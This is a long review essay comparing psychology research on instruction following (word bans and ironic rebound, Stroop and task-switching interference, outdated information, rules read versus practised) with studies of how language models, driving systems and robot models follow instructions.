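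| Measure | Probability of the forbidden word coming next | Ease of detecting the forbidden concept in internal activity |
| Comparison | The longest distracting text after the ban | Prompts that request the concept or leave it out |
| Main result | Forbidden word more probable than at baseline | Requested > forbidden > left out |

Mann and colleagues conclude that rebound appears immediately after the ban and grows when the distracting text is longer or related to the topic. Their data do not support the claim about length. In eight of the nine models, rebound had fallen to half its peak before the distracting text reached the 25th percentile of length. Rebound is also measured against a baseline taken from the longest texts, so it has to approach zero at those lengths.

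Text related to the topic generally produced more rebound than filler did, but this may have little to do with the ban, since a passage about cows and pigs could make "sheep" more likely even without one. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, showed little or no rebound.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no condition that mentions sheep without forbidding them. Language models often repeat recent words, so "my neighbour keeps sheep" might make "sheep" just as likely as an instruction not to mention sheep does. Mann and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads in Llama 3 8B and found that a few in the middle layers strongly raised the probability of forbidden words, while others lowered it. This shows that those heads affect the outcome, but they may just be copying a recent word.

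Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparison with requested concepts partly fills this gap. When they averaged Llama's internal activity over the whole prompt, a forbidden concept scored up to 0.63 higher than one the prompt never mentioned. That average includes the words "white bear", so some of the increase is unsurprising. At the last token alone, the increase peaked at 0.28 in an early layer and then declined. The forbidden concept was also detectable when the prompt described it as a large white arctic mammal without naming it.

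Wegner's theory would make the stronger prediction that a forbidden concept becomes more accessible than one the prompt requests. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find this. A few attention heads attended more to the concept when it was forbidden than when it was requested, but on average the models attended to it slightly less.

The two studies are compatible if mentioning an idea makes it more active and "do not" only partly cancels this effect. In an invented example, a word has a probability of 0.001 when the prompt never mentions it, 0.008 when the prompt forbids it and 0.2 when the prompt requests it. The ban can look like rebound or successful suppression, depending on the baseline, because the word's probability is 3 bits higher than with no mention but 4.6 bits lower than with a request. Neither study measured all three probabilities.

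### Present inside, absent from the answer

Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that the models named the concept in 48% of responses when the prompt requested it, 10% when the prompt did not mention it and none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may partly reflect their method, because they excluded from their analyses of suppression any response that used a forbidden concept. Still, it is consistent with Mittal's finding that models keep following word bans when given extra work.

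The forbidden idea may still have slightly influenced the answers, which were closer in meaning to it than answers to prompts that never mentioned it (*d* = 0.23). For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

Compliance rates miss this kind of hidden influence. But a model may need to represent a banned idea in order to avoid it, much as a person needs to know which finger is forbidden, so detecting the idea inside the model does not show that the ban is failing. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene on the models' activity, so they could not tell whether the hidden representation helps compliance, interferes with it or does neither.

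High compliance with a ban can also be misleading. If a word would appear in only 10% of answers anyway, a model that ignored the ban would still comply 90% of the time. This may be one reason word bans seem so robust under load. A required closing phrase almost never appears by accident, so a model that ignored that instruction would almost always fail.

An idea can influence what a model writes even when the output doesn't mention it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. They wanted to use this reasoning to train other models, but reasoning written backwards from a known answer is poor training material because those models will not have the answer. So the researchers told Qwen3-4B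 not to reveal the answer until the end.

They measured the answer's influence by how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word:

influence = average of [*H*(next word | question) − *H*(next word | question and answer)]

*H* is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more words, and both terms take into account the reasoning so far. The ban reduced the number of words from the answer in the reasoning, but increased the answer's influence on how the model wrote that reasoning. Peng and colleagues attribute this to ironic monitoring, in which the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. Another possible explanation, which doesn't require a process like Wegner's, is that hiding an answer while working towards it is a planning task that makes the answer useful at every step.

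Even a trace of a secret in a model's output may be enough to do harm. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that firmer instructions to keep a secret can leave more trace of it in the model's ordinary output.

### Should instructions be positive?

The case for giving people positively worded instructions is fairly strong when there is one correct action and they have to act quickly. People respond faster to "press right" than to "don't press left", and in Baumann and Ruge's experiments this advantage lasted through all four repetitions. But the difference is about a tenth of a second, which matters little to someone writing an email. Positive wording can also change the request, since "don't turn left" permits going straight on and "turn right" does not.

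The evidence for language models is much weaker. Mann and colleagues suggest telling a model to focus on one thing instead of avoiding another, but they did not test this. Peng and colleagues came closest to testing it. They replaced the ban with a positive task, in which the model wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then followed it. This reduced the overlap in words and the hidden influence of the answer. A version with additional training scored up to 10 points higher on later tests than the approaches based on bans. However, the model also received a new procedure, so we can't attribute the benefit to positive wording alone.

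Word bans work, which is a reason to keep them in prompts that already perform well. It makes sense to add a positive alternative where one exists, as in "describe only the cows and pigs; do not mention sheep". The positive part specifies what to write, and the ban applies to cases the positive part doesn't cover. If the forbidden information is secret and the task doesn't require it, leaving it out of the context is safer than any wording, because a model can't leak information it wasn't given.

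A test of wording should use a word that models often produce unprompted, because a model might avoid a rarer word only because the topic doesn't call for it. The test would compare a prompt that bans the word, a prompt that gives a positive instruction allowing the same answers, and a prompt that mentions the word neutrally. If the word were more likely after the ban than after the neutral mention, that would be evidence of ironic rebound in models. If only the positive instruction made the word less likely without making the answers worse, that would be a good reason to prefer positive wording.

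## New instructions against old habits and earlier instructions

An instruction is harder to follow when people already tend to do something else. That tendency may come from a habit, such as reading any word they look at, or from an earlier instruction that no longer applies. In a language model, training puts habits into the weights, while an earlier instruction stays in the context as text.

### Naming the ink and ignoring the word

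The Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word, sets an instruction against a habit. They read all the time but rarely name ink colours, so if "red" appears in blue ink, the word tends to come to mind first. *Measuring Misophonia*, a study of people's sensitivity to certain sounds, used a typical version, in which participants pressed arrow keys to indicate the colour of the text. The word and the colour matched on half of the trials. Counting only correct responses, the effect is

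Stroop effect = mean response time (mismatch) − mean response time (match)

The conflict mostly slows people down and seldom makes them give the wrong answer.

In task-switching experiments, the competition comes from another instruction. In a 1995 experiment by Rogers and Monsell, people saw a letter and a digit together, such as "G7". They alternated between two trials of classifying the letter as a vowel or consonant and two of classifying the digit as odd or even. They always knew which task was next, but they were still slower on the first trial after each switch. A longer pause before that trial reduced the slowdown, but extending the pause beyond about 600 milliseconds didn't reduce it further. Some slowdown remained even when people had over a second to prepare.

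Psychologists disagree about why. People may be unable to finish preparing until they see what they have to respond to, or the previous task may still be influencing them. Allport, Styles and Hsieh found evidence for the second explanation in 1994. When people alternated between naming ink colours and reading words, switching back to reading slowed them more than switching to colour naming, although reading is the stronger habit. A possible explanation is that they had to suppress reading while naming colours and could not stop suppressing it immediately.

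### A Stroop task made of text

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The models came from 23 families and had 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. In the Stroop task, a label stated each word's colour, and the model had to answer with the label.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
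| Correct when word and colour match | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Loss from conflict (percentage points) | 37.1 | 5.1 |
| Answered with the word itself when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

Conflict hurt the models about seven times as much as it hurt people. The word itself accounted for roughly 84% of the models' errors on these trials (37.6/44.5), compared with 56% of people's.

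The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters came much closer to people. On average, they lost 4.3 points more from conflict than people did, and only three of the nine lost more than people. The uncertainty range for this difference, −3.1 to 14.2 points, includes zero. But nine models are too few to show that size solves the problem, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable link between size and interference across the whole set.

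The comparison with people is uncertain because the text version of the task has no ink, time pressure or reaction times, and no people took it. Time pressure matters a great deal in some of these tasks, such as the go/no-go task, where one colour means "press" and another means "withhold". People wrongly pressed 21% of the time. The nine large models never did, but they were not under time pressure.

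Replacing ink with a label may also remove the habit that the Stroop task is meant to test. People have much more practice at reading words than at naming colours, whereas a model receives both the word and the label as text. A small model that answers with the word may simply have picked the wrong one of two words. Most models did well when the word and label matched, but they could have done so by reading only the word. Models with higher Stroop scores also tended to be better at repeating lists of digits (a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.06 in people), so the text version may partly measure a general ability to handle this kind of prompt.

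Conflict can affect models even when no old habit is involved, as the flanker task shows. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which X and C call for one response, B and V call for another, and only the middle letter counts. In "B B C B B", the Bs suggest the wrong response only because the instructions have just assigned it to them. Six open models from 2024 were right on 40% to 60% of such strings, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when the models were right, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than when all the letters called for the same response.

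A reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 91% of the conflicting strings correctly, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. But its reasoning was just as long when all the letters required the same response, so the length did not reflect the conflict as human reaction times do.

### Long lists of coloured words

Models that accept images can take the Stroop test with real colours. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* reports an experiment in which Patel, Wang and Fan showed such models whole lists of words. When the words didn't match their colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled lists of up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025, gave similar results.

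The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, also reports that accuracy remained excellent when words and colours matched, and that models could read the words almost perfectly. So they had not lost track of the list as a whole. But a model can do both tasks by reading alone, so one that could no longer tell which colour belonged to which word in a long list, and gave the written word instead, would produce the same pattern. Lists of coloured shapes would help separate poor perception of colour from a strong habit of reading.

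When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero. This may parallel an effect in people, who do better on a mismatched word straight after another mismatched word than after a matching one. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this effect as a signature of human control. In a list with only mismatched words, every word after the first has this advantage. But each matching word also adds to the context an answer that agrees with the written word, and the model may also do worse on mixed lists because it continues that pattern.

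In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), most models answered with the written word even when shown only one word. But the question, "What color is the word in this image?", was deliberately ambiguous. Accuracy rose to 60% in a test that told the model to answer with only one colour word, so the preference for the written word depends partly on how the prompt is phrased.

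### When "doctor" means "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, designed a better test of habit for models that only process text. It uses associations between words, which models certainly do learn in training. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor" using only this glossary. The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with only weak associations to either answer, such as "class". For each prompt *x*, Wang calculated how strongly the model preferred the correct answer:

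S(x) = ln P(forest | x) − ln P(hospital | x)

interference = average S(control prompts) − S(conflict prompt)

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model from 2024, S was 8.03 with "doctor" and 16.78 with "class", an interference of 8.75, or 8.61 when averaged over six control words. The model favoured "forest" over "hospital" by about 19 million to one when the defined word was "class", and by about 3,000 to one when it was "doctor". It would almost certainly choose "forest" either way, so an accuracy score would not reveal the conflict.

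This example is much stronger than average. Wang tested 176 words with four kinds of prompt on 11 open models or model versions, none with more than 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, and about a fifth of the word and prompt combinations showed no interference. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference.

Wang measured the strength of each habit by asking for a word related to "doctor", without giving any definition, and recording how much the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". After allowing for factors such as word frequency and model size, interference was 0.114 higher for each additional unit of preference. If the odds favouring the usual answer were 22,000 times higher for one word than for another (ten units), interference would be about 1.1 higher, which reduces the odds of the correct answer by a factor of three.

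The effect is modest for such a large difference in habit, and it did not hold for every kind of definition. When the prompt redefined a word as its opposite, as in "small means big", habit strength made no reliable difference. These items also had the least interference (1.16, compared with 3.97 for arbitrary pairs such as "doctor" and "forest"). Wang calls them the closest match to the Stroop task, but their prompts called for a synonym instead of a related word, which may account for some of the difference.

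### Restoring the new meaning

Wang also tested which internal activity could undo the interference, using five versions of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These tests used only the opposites. Take a prompt that defines "small" as "big" and asks for a synonym of "small". Wang copied activity from a control prompt into this one at three points: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the same word in the question. The result was a recovery score,

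R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_control − M_conflict)

where M is the model's final score for the correct answer minus its score for the usual one. R is 0 if the copying changes nothing and 1 if it removes all the interference.

Copying activity at all three points gave average recovery scores between 0.92 and 1.06. Some of this recovery is expected, because the prompts contain different words at two of the points, and copying activity there at an early layer is almost like replacing "small" with the control word. The point where the new meaning appears is more informative, because both prompts contain "big" there. When Wang took the activity for that point from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average recovery was negative in every model.

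Copying activity from either the matching item or a different item made the usual answer less likely, but only activity from the matching item kept the score for the correct answer from falling even further. This suggests that restoring the instructed answer requires the model to retain the new meaning as well as weaken the old association. However, activity from a different item generally belonged to a different word, so it may have failed because it introduced the wrong word. And since habit strength made no reliable difference for opposites, the experiment can't explain why stronger habits interfere more with other definitions.

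### Instructions that contradict training

Instruction tuning creates habits of its own, such as giving correct answers, arranging advice in lists and adding comments to code. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, wrote 1,012 questions in English and Chinese that go against such conventions. One asks for ten tips on building a good physique without separate paragraphs or a list. Another contains ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five right. These are some of the English scores, in percent:

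| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberate errors | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 76 | 83 | 68 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 60 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67 | 80 | 47 | 90 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54 | 80 | 58 | 58 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40 | 85 | 22 | 22 | 35 |

Models were good at leaving out comments, although well-written code in their training data usually has them. This fits the evidence that models follow bans on particular words quite reliably. They had more trouble with unusual formatting and deliberate errors, and reasoning made a large difference there.

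Reasoning made Qwen3 much worse at flawed questions, such as multiple-choice questions with no correct option. But these questions test whether the model detects the flaw and points it out, not whether it follows an instruction that conflicts with a habit.

The version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning came fifth on a standard test of instruction following but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. A model can therefore be good at ordinary instructions and much worse at unusual ones. It is less clear that habits cause the gap, because getting exactly five answers right requires a model to count and plan as well as overcome a habit of being correct. *Inverse IFEval* lacks control prompts like Wang's, which keep the required answer the same and change only the strength of the competing association.

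### Old values that still compete

Models also have to handle instructions that replace earlier ones, such as when a user asks for French and then switches to English. On the English "mid-turn instruction modification" questions in *Inverse IFEval*, models scored between 40% and 85%. The most detailed experiments, however, replace facts rather than instructions.

Psychologists use the term proactive interference when earlier information makes it harder to recall newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models on this with streams of changing values, such as a patient's blood pressure readings, of which only the latest counts. In the main experiment, the stream contained 46 names, each with between 3 and 400 values, in mixed order. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values per name, *n*:

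accuracy ≈ a − b log₂(n)

Every doubling of *n* lowers the score by about the same number of percentage points. A model that went from 100% at three values to zero at 400 would lose about 14 points per doubling. Larger models declined more slowly, but models that accept longer texts had no significant advantage.

The errors suggest that old values interfered with the current one. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and at the highest loads models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

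Wang and Sun then added instructions, late in the stream, to forget all previous values for a name. This raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and many of the wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction. Asking models to work out where the answer would be did not help. They correctly said it was at the end but were no better at retrieving it, another case of a model stating what to do and not doing it.

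A fake exchange worked much better. The researchers inserted a question about the current values, an invented answer attributed to the model, and a new user request followed by the remaining updates. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45, though its accuracy still declined as updates accumulated.

Wang and Sun contrast these results with earlier research, which found that human accuracy levels off as outdated information accumulates and that people can benefit from an instruction to forget. But those findings come from separate studies of working memory, in which people did not have to track 46 names through hundreds of changes. The models tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle far more updates.

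In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) argues that old values interfere because attention has no built-in way to remove outdated entries. Xie added a small network that learns to reduce the attention given to entries that later ones have replaced. In a tiny model with 793,000 parameters, this produced 99.5% accuracy at an interference depth of five and 97% at ten, while five alternatives without the learned network stayed below 18%. This shows that a model can learn to discount outdated information. But ordinary large models are already nearly perfect when there are only a few updates, so the alternatives' poor results are weak evidence of how much such models would gain from the added network.

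Errors after a rule change do not always come from following the old rule. De Langis and colleagues also gave models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape. The rule changes periodically without warning. Healthy adults are correct on about 77% of trials, and 12% of their responses follow the previous rule. With similar instructions, the six text models were correct on only 12% to 32% of trials, but at most 9% of their responses followed the previous rule. Most of their errors fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. The models had apparently never settled on a rule that could persist. Because participants have to infer the rule, the test doesn't show what happens when a new instruction explicitly replaces an old one.

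### Finished tasks

A finished task can also affect how a model does the next one. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It compared accuracy on questions asked alone with accuracy on the same questions after six completed examples of a different task. After six news summaries, accuracy on algebra questions fell by 8% to 23%, depending on the model. After six judgements of whether film reviews were positive, Llama's accuracy fell by 13% but Mistral's rose by 12%. When the film reviews were the new task, accuracy changed by only a few percent in either direction.

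This looks less consistent than the human switch cost, but psychologists compare a switch with a repetition of the same task, not with a fresh start. By that standard, the models' drops in algebra accuracy after news summaries are larger. Mistral's accuracy was 33% higher after six algebra examples than with no history, and 23% lower after six summaries. But the algebra examples included correct answers, so the difference combines the harm from switching with the benefit of seeing how to do the task.

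Finished tasks affect people too. In a typical experiment, people get a prospective memory task, such as pressing a special key when they see a certain symbol. The experimenters later say the task is over but still show the symbol occasionally. In 2012, Walser, Fischer and Goschke found that people responded more slowly to these old cues than to other unusual symbols. Some people also press the old key by mistake. Bugg and Scullin found in 2013 that this mistake was more common among people who had never had a chance to carry out the task than among those who had.

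It may therefore be easier for people to drop an intention they have completed than one that someone has cancelled. Similarly, in Wang and Sun's experiment, a fake exchange that made the earlier request look finished was successful, while telling the model to forget it did little. The similarity is only suggestive, because the fake exchange also marked the start of a new user message, and that clear boundary may be what helped.

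In Monsell and Graham's experiment, old rules kept interfering after people had been told to forget them, especially the rules they had practised most. Completing an intention may help people stop treating it as unfinished, but repetition strengthens the link between the picture and the key.

### Which conflict is closer to the human one?

The human Stroop effect is more like a habit in a model's weights than an old instruction in its context. The habit comes from long exposure, survives an explicit instruction to do something else, and can weaken the correct response without changing it. Wang's results also show that stronger associations cause more interference for most kinds of definition. This is some evidence that interference arises under similar conditions in people and models, although the effect was modest and the models were small.

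An old instruction that remains in a model's context has no close human equivalent. When experimenters tell people to drop a rule, it no longer appears on the screen and can influence them only through memory. A model is more like someone reading a long document in which every earlier version of a rule is still visible. People also retain some of the practice they got from carrying out a rule, whereas a model's earlier answers can influence it only by being in the context.

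A new instruction could compete with both a habit and an earlier instruction in the same prompt. For example, a glossary might define "doctor" as "river" and later replace that definition with "forest". Too much probability on "hospital" would then reflect the model's habit, and too much on "river" would reflect the old definition. Adding a note that the first definition was only for an exercise that is now finished should lower the probability of "river" but leave that of "hospital" largely unchanged.

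Software can completely remove an outdated instruction's influence by deleting it or starting a new conversation without it, but neither step removes a habit stored in the model's weights. For habits, the studies above give more reason to use a larger model or let the model reason before it answers, though neither is certain to work.

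## Whether the content of an instruction or only its form guides behaviour

The content of an instruction is what it asks for. Its form is how it asks, including the wording and how much it leaves people to work out. A car that turns left when its passenger says "turn left" may be following the instruction, but it may also turn left at that junction whatever the passenger says, or have learned to respond to those exact words without being able to handle "take the next left". Researchers can test whether content or form guides behaviour by changing one and keeping the other constant.

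### Rules that people read and rules they work out

Form makes some difference to people too. Baumann and Ruge describe a 2021 study by Pereg and Meiran in which each new task had two letters and two keys. Sometimes people read only one rule in full, such as "P: right key", and learned that the other letter was T, so they had to infer that T went with the left key. The task was the same as if they had read both rules.

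Pereg and Meiran ran three experiments with 40 people each. In most conditions, people applied stated rules more efficiently than inferred ones, but only on the first trial after the instructions. In the first experiment, this advantage averaged about 26 milliseconds. It shrank from 47 milliseconds in the first 50 tasks to 12 in the last 50, possibly because people got better at inferring the rules. The advantage did not reliably shrink in the other two experiments.

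The advantage was also absent when people first used a rule on a later trial. Pereg and Meiran infer that people prepare the whole task on the first trial, including the rule that has not come up yet.

In the first experiment, people spent 0.3 to 0.4 seconds longer on the instructions when they had to infer a rule. They could have taken even longer, so lack of time does not explain why inferred rules remained harder to apply. But the two kinds of rule differ in more than form, because people never saw T together with "left" and may have remembered that pair less well.

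In any case, the impairment is small and brief. The automatic effects of instructions also persist through some changes of form, such as from pictures to written names in Longman and colleagues' experiments, and perhaps from key presses to spoken answers.

### People and models given the wrong question

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and language models the same instructions, some of them misleading or irrelevant. Each item had two sentences with an instruction between them. The obvious task was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. Some instructions asked for that judgement, some asked for something else, such as whether the sentences shared many words, and some were irrelevant remarks.

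For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the instruction and the obvious task required opposite answers. One item pairs the fact that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe with the claim that a female rabbit is a buck. The sentences share many words, so the answer to the instruction is yes. But the claim does not follow from the fact, so the answer to the obvious task is no.

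Each person saw one test item before anything else. The researchers excluded 93 people who finished suspiciously fast, which left 504 in the analysis. People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the instruction asked whether the sentences had the same meaning, none of their answers matched the obvious task. GPT-4 and T0++, an open model, answered the obvious task every time, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 did so 60% of the time. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 was the closest model to people, although its results varied widely between instructions.

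People and models responded similarly to irrelevant instructions. When a complaint about grammatical inflections replaced the question, people did the obvious task correctly 79% of the time, and the four models did so 67% to 83% of the time. This undercuts Webson and Pavlick's 2022 argument that models must use instructions differently from people because they do well even when the instructions are irrelevant. People also do the most likely task when nobody gives them one.

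People also did not always do what the instruction asked. Each person later answered two more questions with misleading instructions, and only 238 of the 504 answered both as instructed. In a small pilot, students had to judge the grammar of sentences that were all grammatical, and one began to wonder whether "grammar" was supposed to include whether the statement was true. People can reinterpret an instruction when its literal meaning seems pointless, and a simple obedience score would count that as an error.

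These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and GPT-4 already differed from the rest. No later study seems to have given the same misleading instructions to both people and current models.

### The same scene with a different instruction

Webson and colleagues' misleading items rely on a control that works in many other settings. Researchers present the same situation with two instructions that call for different responses. A system that ignores the instruction may get one right by luck or habit, but it cannot reliably get both right.

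Rewording an instruction tests something else, because the response should then stay the same. A system that ignores instructions passes this test easily. So researchers need both tests, and preferably one that combines familiar words in a new way:

| How the system works | Opposite instruction, same scene | Same instruction, new wording | New combination of familiar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Fails | Response stays the same | Fails |
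| Treats the wording as a label | Succeeds if trained on both | Fails | Fails |
| Uses the meaning | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, used opposite instructions to test models that drive a car from camera images and a passenger's requests. The car starts twice from the same simulated scene. The passenger might ask it to turn left in one run and go straight on in the other, when both are safe and possible. The main test had 64 such pairs of instructions, each in three wordings. The results obey a simple identity:

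success on single instructions − success on pairs = ½ × share of pairs with exactly one success

A car that always turned left would score 50% on single instructions at such junctions and 0% on pairs.

The six main systems did badly on both measures. LMDrive had the highest success rate on single instructions, 12.2%, but completed no pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo each completed 2 of 192 pairs (1.04%), and the other three completed none. In total, 93.2% of successful runs had no matching success with the opposite instruction. Driving well did not guarantee following instructions. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road, but it completed no pairs.

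The 93.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because success was so rare. If all the tests were equally hard and success with one instruction were independent of success with the other, about 91% of successes would still lack a match. LMDrive's results are stronger evidence, because it carried out 14 instructions in all three wordings but never succeeded with the alternative to any of them. This is what one would expect from a system with a preferred action in each scene.

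In a more direct test on recorded road scenes, changing the instruction hardly changed the path that four systems predicted for the car. Across 441 pairs of instructions, the reference paths for the two instructions were 4.0 metres apart on average, but the predicted paths were only 0.2 to 0.4 metres apart.

Wording mattered in the few cases where the systems succeeded. SimLingo carried out 15 of the 128 instructions in at least one wording, but it failed 9 of those 15 when they were worded differently. For example, it succeeded with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed the safety check with "At this intersection, go left". Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which the test does not separate from the effect of wording.

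You et al. suggest that training may have made the instructions unnecessary. If the training data pair each scene with one expert path and an instruction describing it, a model can learn to reproduce the path from the scene alone. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training. Alternatively, a model might register both instructions but be unable to carry out one of them.

### Commands as labels for trained tasks

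If an unnecessary instruction were the whole problem, training that made it necessary should solve it. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, trained nine robot models on 75 tasks that began from only six kinds of scene, so a robot usually could not tell from the scene what to do. They measured this uncertainty as

H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here *T* is the task and *S* is the starting scene. The value is 0 bits if every scene has only one task, and 4 bits if every scene has 16 equally common tasks. RoboFollow had 3.78 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks. LIBERO, an older set of robot tasks, had 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two.

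The tests then moved the objects, recombined familiar parts of the instructions, or did both. The researchers scored separately whether the robot attempted the right thing and whether it succeeded, so that clumsiness would not count as misunderstanding. These are the scores for attempting the right thing, in percent, for π0.5, the best model overall:

| Test | Spatial relations | Object properties |
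|---|---|---|
| As in training | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Objects swapped | 45.5 | 77.5 |
| Instruction recombined | 58.0 | 32.4 |
| Both changed | 44.9 | 34.2 |
| As in training, empty instruction | 16.0 | 16.6 |

The last row shows that the model did use the commands, since it rarely attempted the right thing without them. But commands worked much better as cues for tasks the model had practised than as descriptions of what to do. An earlier version, π0, scored 98.2% on spatial relations but zero when the objects swapped places. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models treat instructions as "shallow task identifiers".

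Poor vision is part of the problem. After training, π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects in a scene correctly. Even in episodes where it had answered correctly, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time. This looks like another case of a model failing to act on what it can correctly report, but three correct answers are very weak evidence for it.

A stronger vision model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 19 of the 20 questions. Yet a robot model built on it attempted the right thing only 68% of the time in familiar tests and 6% to 31% in the others. Training on the robot tasks may have damaged its understanding of scenes. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing questions about images into the training, but that did not solve the problem.

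Training with more varied wording helped π0.5 handle some changes. When the researchers used five wordings per task instead of one, its score rose from 73% to 79% with swapped objects and from 42% to 53% when both the objects and the instruction changed. Its score stayed at about 32% with recombined instructions alone. Learning that several sentences mean the same thing apparently did not teach the model to build a new task from familiar words.

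RoboFollow shows that making instructions necessary is not enough to make a model use their content, because it can learn 75 commands as 75 labels. This result may not apply to general language models, which have seen far more varied instructions than these robots, which had about 50 demonstrations of each task.

### Close variants of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 recent language models answer questions that most people find easy. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, more than half of them with images. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions in a group involve the same kind of task but use different names, clause orders or pictures, and their correct answers may differ.

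Each model tried every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the probability that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

P(4 of 4) = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. One mistake in six tries reduces this probability from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the four probabilities in a group gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

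The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92%. Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93% on a single try to 74%.

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall reflected in the 86% came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong with the same wording. The other half came from questions that it failed every time. About 73% of wrong answers were errors in reading an image. The 86% therefore should not be read as a measure of sensitivity to wording.

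The groups give somewhat better evidence that small changes matter. When one of the top 12 models had any failures in a group of four questions, they were usually all on a single question. A model that lacked the underlying skill should have had trouble with the others too. But different models tended to fail on the same question in a group, so some variants were probably harder and not just different in form.

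In 8% of wrong answers, the models more clearly followed the form of the question rather than its content. They solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of responding to the detail that had changed. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle even though the question had altered the condition that answer depends on. The early models in Webson and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly, often answering the question that would usually be asked.

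People might not do better on the stricter measure. Four people answered the original question in each group, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, a person would get four in a row right 68% of the time and sixteen in a row 21% of the time. Real answers are not independent, since someone who understands a question will probably get it right again. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 70 people on everyday reasoning, then asked them again the questions they had got wrong. Their two answers to these questions were only moderately consistent.

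Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer the variants or to answer the same question twice, so their results do not show whether people are more consistent than the best models. A fair comparison would give people the same groups of questions, spread over several days so that they could not simply remember their earlier answers.

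## Instructions against practice, feedback and training

People usually read a rule before they get experience with it. Practice can then strengthen the rule, and feedback can contradict it. Training is the nearest thing a language model has to lasting experience, and developers can also use instructions as training material.

### Rules people have read and rules they have used

*Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* (Wenke, De Houwer and colleagues, 2014) compared instructed and practised rules in a single task. Before each of 20 blocks, 25 students read four new rules, such as to press the left key for E and S and the right key for H and Q. They then saw rows of three symbols and responded only to the middle one. The outer symbols called for either the same key as the middle one, as when an E appeared between two Ss, or the other key, as when it appeared between two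 Hs.

In half of the blocks, two of the four symbols appeared only in the middle and the other two only at the sides. The students therefore never pressed a key for the symbols at the sides, although they had read rules for them. In the other blocks, after the first four trials, every symbol could appear in either position, so the students practised all four rules. These are the delays from conflicting side symbols, in milliseconds, after those first four trials:

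| | Side symbols only read about | Side symbols also practised |
|---|---|---|
| First half of block | 18 | 19 |
| Second half of block | 4 | 23 |
| Whole block | 11 | 21 |
| Whole block, response speeds matched | 12 | 14 |

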